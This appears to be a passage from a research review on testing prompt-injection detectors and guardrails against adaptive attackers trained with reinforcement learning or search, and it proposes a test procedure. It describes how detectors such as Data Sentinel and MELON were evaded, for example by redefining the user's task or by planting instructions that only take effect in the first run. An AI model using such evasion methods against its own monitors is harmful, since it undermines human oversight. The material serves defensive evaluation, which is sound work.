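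No study has compared an attacker that updates its weights with one that adds to a list of strategies, using the same model and the same number of queries. The closest comparison is in *DARWIN*, where the attacker from MAGIC, trained by reinforcement learning, got 82.5% of HarmBench requests past Qwen3Guard. But that attacker had trained against a different defender, and it writes each prompt without feedback from the last one. Its lower score may be due more to those differences than to how it learned. A list also has practical advantages, because developers can read it and old strategies stay on it.

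### Catching more attacks and blocking more harmless requests

A guardrail can raise its detection rate by flagging anything unusual. Qi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the attacker disguise harmless prompts too, so that a disguise alone would not indicate whether a prompt was harmful. Leaving these examples out raised both the guardrail's detection rate and its false alarms. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts the guardrail flagged in PIQA, a set of everyday questions, and in the harmless part of the jailbreak benchmark JBB-Behaviors.

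| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Behaviors, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, plain and disguised | 1.2 | 20.0 |
| Harmless prompts, plain only | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| No harmless prompts | 41.8 | 75.0 |

Both of the worse guardrails had higher detection rates than the best version, so developers who looked only at that rate would have preferred them. The best version still flagged a fifth of the harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors, compared with 41% for YuFeng-XGuard.

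False alarms also add up when an agent makes many tool calls. On VIOLA, a separate benchmark of recorded agent sessions, the trained guard from *AgentPolicyForge* wrongly blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 harmless sessions, which averaged about 15 calls each. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 7% per call would disrupt two thirds of such sessions.

A test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests can make stricter blocking look better than it would be where attacks are rare. In the main test of *AgentPolicyForge*, blocking everything the guardrail flagged stopped 28 more attacks and disrupted 27 more harmless scenarios. If only 1% of 10,000 requests were attacks, the same error rates would mean stopping about five more attacks and blocking about 500 more harmless requests. The stricter rule would then be worth using only if stopping one attack mattered more than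 wrongly blocking about 95 harmless requests.

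## What a detector's survival against a trained attacker shows

Suppose a company freezes its guardrail, trains an attacker against it, and finds that no attack gets through. The company would like to conclude that real attackers will fail too. This only follows if four things are true:

- The attacker was strong enough to find a weakness if there was one.
- Its goal, and what it could see and change, matched those of the real attackers.
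- The judge correctly decided which attempts succeeded.
- The developers had not already tuned the detector on this attacker.

Showing that a detector has a weakness takes much less evidence than showing that it is robust. One successful attack is enough, however the attacker found it, once someone has checked that the attack is valid. Failed attacks are evidence only about what that attacker can do, so the detector may be much more exploitable than the test suggests.

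### What zero successes rule out

Even for a single attacker, zero successes don't imply a success rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. After 300 failures, the largest $p$ that would still give this result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The company can therefore be 95% confident that this attacker's success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

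A 1% success rate can still be a problem if attackers persist. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. To be confident that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing even one success, the company would need to see about 5,800 attempts fail in a row.

These figures also depend on the attempts being independent, which they aren't if the attacker has narrowed to a few tricks. If its 300 attacks are slight variations on ten tricks, and the detector treats all variations of a trick alike, the test amounts to ten attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 26%.

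*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much longer run of failed attacks. A language model revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to make other models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, this would put the attacker's success rate below 0.02%. But each attack built on earlier ones, so the real limit is less certain. If the filter and the leak count relied on searches for the same strings, both could have missed a disguised secret.

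### Twelve published defences

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, or on general attack methods that aren't adapted to how the defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

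Some of the 12 were language models with special training or instructions, and others were detectors. The researchers used search, not reinforcement learning, to attack four detectors that screen text for prompt injection. A language model with fixed weights rewrote earlier attempts based on the agent's response, the detector's confidence and whether the detector had flagged the text. The table shows the results on tasks from AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The success columns give the percentage of scenarios in which an attack worked. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The median leaves out scenarios that the search never broke.

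| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack in every scenario, so it would have passed a test that used only that attack. It also resisted the search better than the other detectors did, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as it did without a detector. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from flagging too many harmless inputs. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even this much robustness at an acceptable false positive rate.

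When GPT-5 Mini was the agent, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a detector. Someone who tested GPT-5 Mini only with a detector could have credited the detector with resistance that came from the model. Search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a detector and with PromptGuard.

### Data Sentinel and a new attacker

Data Sentinel, another of the 12, is a detector that asks a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it, so Data Sentinel flags the text. The developers had already prepared the detector for adaptive attacks by tuning the model with a minimax objective, which trains it against attacks chosen to evade detection. They reported that the detector missed almost no attacks.

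Nasr and colleagues trained a new attacker against Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning. The attacker had the method section of Data Sentinel's paper. In each session it made five attempts, with feedback after each one, and GRPO updated its weights by comparing sessions. Its reward rose as the main model became more likely to produce the attacker's chosen output and as the checking model became more likely to repeat the key, with the second term weighted 1.5 times as heavily as the first.

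The attacker got past Data Sentinel in every case. The hijacked model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. The successful attack redefined the user's task instead of adding an obviously separate command, so the checking model could still repeat the key.

The attacker's early attempts all scored poorly, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. If the researchers had stopped before then, Data Sentinel would have appeared to survive. Its minimax training had prepared it only for attacks its developers' own search could find.

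### Later retests

Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the difference varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several defences, including PIGuard, PromptGuard and Data Sentinel. With Qwen3-4B as the protected model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

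In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the same three detectors. They trained it on 100 examples of one question-answering task and tested it on 13 kinds of task, with each detector protecting Qwen3-4B. All figures in the table are average percentages.

| Detector | Better of two fixed attacks | PISmith, per attempt | PISmith, within ten attempts | Tasks completed without attack |
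|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 92 | 100 | 74 |
| PIGuard | 27 | 82 | 92 | 72 |
| PromptGuard | 30 | 89 | 96 | 66 |
| Data Sentinel | 26 | 52 | 63 | 55 |

Much of Data Sentinel's apparent lead in robustness comes from tasks on which it blocks nearly everything. On one task that involves finding a passage in a long text, PISmith succeeded only 2% of the time, but even with no attack, the protected model's accuracy was only 8%, compared with 100% without the detector. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, Data Sentinel left the model's accuracy at 99%, and PISmith succeeded 83% of the time.

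### When the attacker is too weak

An attack can fail because the attacker is weak. Yin and colleagues trained three attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. All three attackers started from the same language model and were trained on the same examples. The one trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded on 5% of attempts. RL-Hammer, which also trains the attacker against an undefended model, reached 48%, and PISmith reached 87%. Anyone who had tried only ordinary GRPO might have thought Meta-SecAlign-8B was nearly secure.

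Ordinary GRPO failed because most groups of attempts contained no success to learn from, and the attacker soon began to repeat the few attacks that had worked. PISmith adds a bonus for less predictable wording, but only when the attacker's output becomes too repetitive. It also multiplies the advantage of successful attempts by

$$1 + 4 \times \frac{0.5 - \bar r}{0.5}$$

whenever the average reward $\bar r$ is below 0.5. If one attempt in a group of 15 succeeds, its advantage rises from about 3.7 to 16.7. Without the wording bonus, PISmith's success rate was 9%. Without the multiplier, it was 57%.

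PISmith can also fail. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, reports running PISmith against its own model, but PISmith received no useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

A safety-trained language model used as the attacker may also refuse to write attacks, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found. These refusals look like successes for the defence unless someone reads the attempts.

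*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the clearest warning that a model that withstands one attacker can still fail against another. It tested language models as agents in 100 scenarios. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and tried to improve one another's attacks, but their weights were not trained. When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash, they never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, though 3.8 Flash succeeded about 1% of the time in another set of runs. When the attackers also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, they succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget of 320.

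Zero successes in 100 scenarios would put a weaker attacker's success rate below about 3%, which may well be correct. But that figure poorly predicted the stronger attacker's success rate against the same defender. The researchers had turned off Google's separate safety filters, so these rates apply to the model alone.

Memory also made the attackers stronger. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Argon attackers succeeded in 65% of scenarios when they started each one from scratch, and in 95% when they could save successful strategies and use them in later scenarios. A test that resets the attacker after every scenario can therefore underestimate someone who attacks the same system for weeks.

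### Goals, access and the judge

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker considerably. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON concludes that they came from planted instructions. A search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of the method. The success rate rose because the attacker learned to write instructions that took effect only in the first run.

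Attackers also succeed more often when they get feedback. When Zhang and colleagues tested the attacker from CoER on an untrained agent, the attacker succeeded in 29.6% of cases without a record of the agent's actions or of its own earlier attempts, and in 38.8% of cases with both. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, letting the 3.8 Flash attackers read the defender's private reasoning raised their success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 27% to 39%.

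Testers can also give the attacker more access than a real attacker would have. The search attack on PIGuard used the detector's confidence score, which someone outside a company usually can't see. But if the company uses a detector that anyone can download, an attacker can practise on a private copy.

The choice of goal matters because an attacker searches only for what it is rewarded for finding. Kurakin and colleagues used harmless goals, such as recording health data when the user had asked for a tutoring session. This tests whether an agent follows planted instructions at all. The success rate for theft or fraud could be lower, because the agent might recognise the harm and refuse an instruction planted in the same place. An attacker trained only to steal data could also miss an easy way to make the agent cancel bookings.

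Mistakes by the judge can make a detector look weaker or stronger than it is. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a language model called StruQ, their attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, because models tend to continue repetition. The higher score revealed little about StruQ's security. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

When a detector seems to survive, the bigger danger is that the judge has missed real successes. The scoring program in Kurakin and colleagues' study counts an attack as successful only if the agent makes almost exactly the right tool call. If the agent records two of the attacker's three health readings correctly and gets the third wrong, the attempt scores 0.82 and counts as a failure. A company might well consider this a successful attack, since the agent followed the planted instruction.

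### Changing the opponent

A detector can do well against an attacker because it trained on that attacker's output, as RADAR seems to have done. *WARD* (2026) therefore tests its guardrail for web-browsing agents against both the attacker used in training and an adaptive attack from outside the project.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) shows what a new opponent can do to a detector that seems secure. An attacker sends an image classifier thousands of slightly different images to find a small change that alters the classification. A detector looks for images that seem to belong to such a sequence and, when it finds one, has the classifier return a wrong answer to mislead the attacker.

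The researchers repeatedly froze either the attacker or the detector and trained the other with reinforcement learning. The attacker could adjust the settings of an existing attack called BAGS and make up to 5,000 queries per image. An attack counted as successful if the final change to the image was small enough. The table shows the attacker's success rate on 100 test cases from each of two image collections.

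| Stage | CIFAR-10, small photographs | MNIST, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained against standard BAGS | 0% | 0% |
| New attacker trained against the frozen detector | 30% | 39% |
| Detector retrained against that frozen attacker | 0% | 0% |

The detector's perfect record at the first stage ended as soon as an attacker trained against it. Its perfect record at the last stage deserves the same caution, because the attacker had stopped learning. The system still classified harmless images almost as accurately as before, so the detector was not simply blocking everything.

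Some of the attacker's 30% on CIFAR-10 may come from a new ability rather than from training, because at the second stage it could also disguise its queries by transforming the images. The MNIST attacker did better without this ability. When both sides later trained at the same time, the attacker's best results were 5% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on MNIST.

A newer experiment changes the opponent without training it against the defender. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained defenders to protect a simulated computer network by shutting down machines or restricting their connections. These defenders act on alerts rather than producing them. During training they faced three simple attackers, which explored the network at random or in a fixed order.

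The researchers separately trained an attacker with reinforcement learning to reach valuable data in as few steps as possible. Every defender earned a lower return against it than against the simple attackers, including one that followed a hand-written rule. The new attacker tended to take routes through software vulnerabilities, which were faster and raised fewer alerts. It had not trained against these defenders, and an attacker that had could do even more damage.

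Nyberg and colleagues point out that they based the attacker's reward on what the network's owner values, but real attackers may want something else. The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real network.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On each of 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search method succeeded on 69% of them.

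This comparison favours people because it compares one run of the search with the combined results of everyone who tried a scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Still, a company has to worry about the best of its many attackers, so the combined result is the right one to use.

The competition also shows why the success rate per attempt can mislead. Between 0% and 2.4% of submissions against MELON worked, depending on the agent's model, but people still found 69 successful attacks. The rates don't measure the detectors well either. For five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. A detector that only blocks attacks is unlikely to have made them easier, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how hard they tried.

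Automated attackers have improved since then, and GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers in OpenAI's 2026 comparison. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people wrote for a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Those attacks were written for other models, so new human attacks could succeed more often. But the group of Argon agents succeeded in a third of its scenarios against one of these Gemini models, so resistance to a collection of human attacks is no longer strong evidence of security either.

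### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. One could object that real attackers have limited money and patience, so a detector that takes great effort to beat is good enough. But in the researchers' view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

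I think the objection is right that the resources an attack takes matter, but that doesn't make these detectors secure. The search usually needed fewer than 50 queries in the scenarios it broke. Attackers can also reuse their training across many targets. PISmith trained on one kind of task and then worked on 12 others. And an attack that takes too many resources today may become practical when a better model comes out, as the jump from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon suggests.

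The objection is stronger when a company can limit the number of attempts. Suppose it suspends an account after five flagged messages, and each attack has a 1% chance of getting through. One account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success. With 20 accounts, the attacker has 100 attempts and the chance is back to 63%. The limit helps only if new accounts are hard to get and the attacker can't practise elsewhere.

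Testers can report how the attacker's success rate grows with the number of queries, instead of choosing one realistic budget. Each company can then judge which part of the curve applies to it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may still be worth using even if it stops only careless attackers.

### A test procedure

A company that wants its detector's survival to count as evidence could test it as follows:

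1. **Freeze the detector.** Fix its version, its threshold and any filters around it. Measure the false positive rate on harmless inputs that played no part in setting the threshold. Decide in advance what each result would mean, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does in its published protocol.
2. **Check that the attacker can learn.** Train it against an undefended system or a weaker detector as well. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) follows this approach, with a separate attacker for each defended and undefended version of a model. If the attacker fails everywhere, its failure against the detector means little.
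3. **Train several new attackers.** Use different random seeds and different starting models, including one that doesn't refuse to write attacks. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a particular weakness, one run will probably miss it, but five independent runs have a 92% chance of finding it at least once.
4. **Vary the reward.** Train some attackers only to succeed, and others with different penalties for detection or rewards for variety, so that the test covers both blatant and faint attacks.
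5. **Add search and people.** Tell both how the detector works. Let them keep what they learn from one scenario to the next.
6. **Read the attempts.** Check the successes for attacks that fooled only the judge, and check a sample of the failures for real successes that it missed.
7. **Report success against budget.** Give the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and more queries, at the fixed false positive rate. Show each attacker separately, then count the scenarios that at least one of them broke.

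An attacker's query budget should include the queries used in training. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, PISmith made only ten attempts per scenario, but only after using 15,000 queries in training. Its total was 32,000, compared with between 74,000 and 194,000 for three search methods that started afresh on each scenario. Reinforcement learning used fewer queries there because the training queries were spread over 1,700 scenarios. For someone with a single target, search could use fewer.

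If the company retrains its detector on the attacks it finds, it needs new attackers for the next test. The old ones can still show whether the detector now misses attacks it had learned to catch, but their failure is no longer evidence that it would resist an attacker it wasn't trained against.
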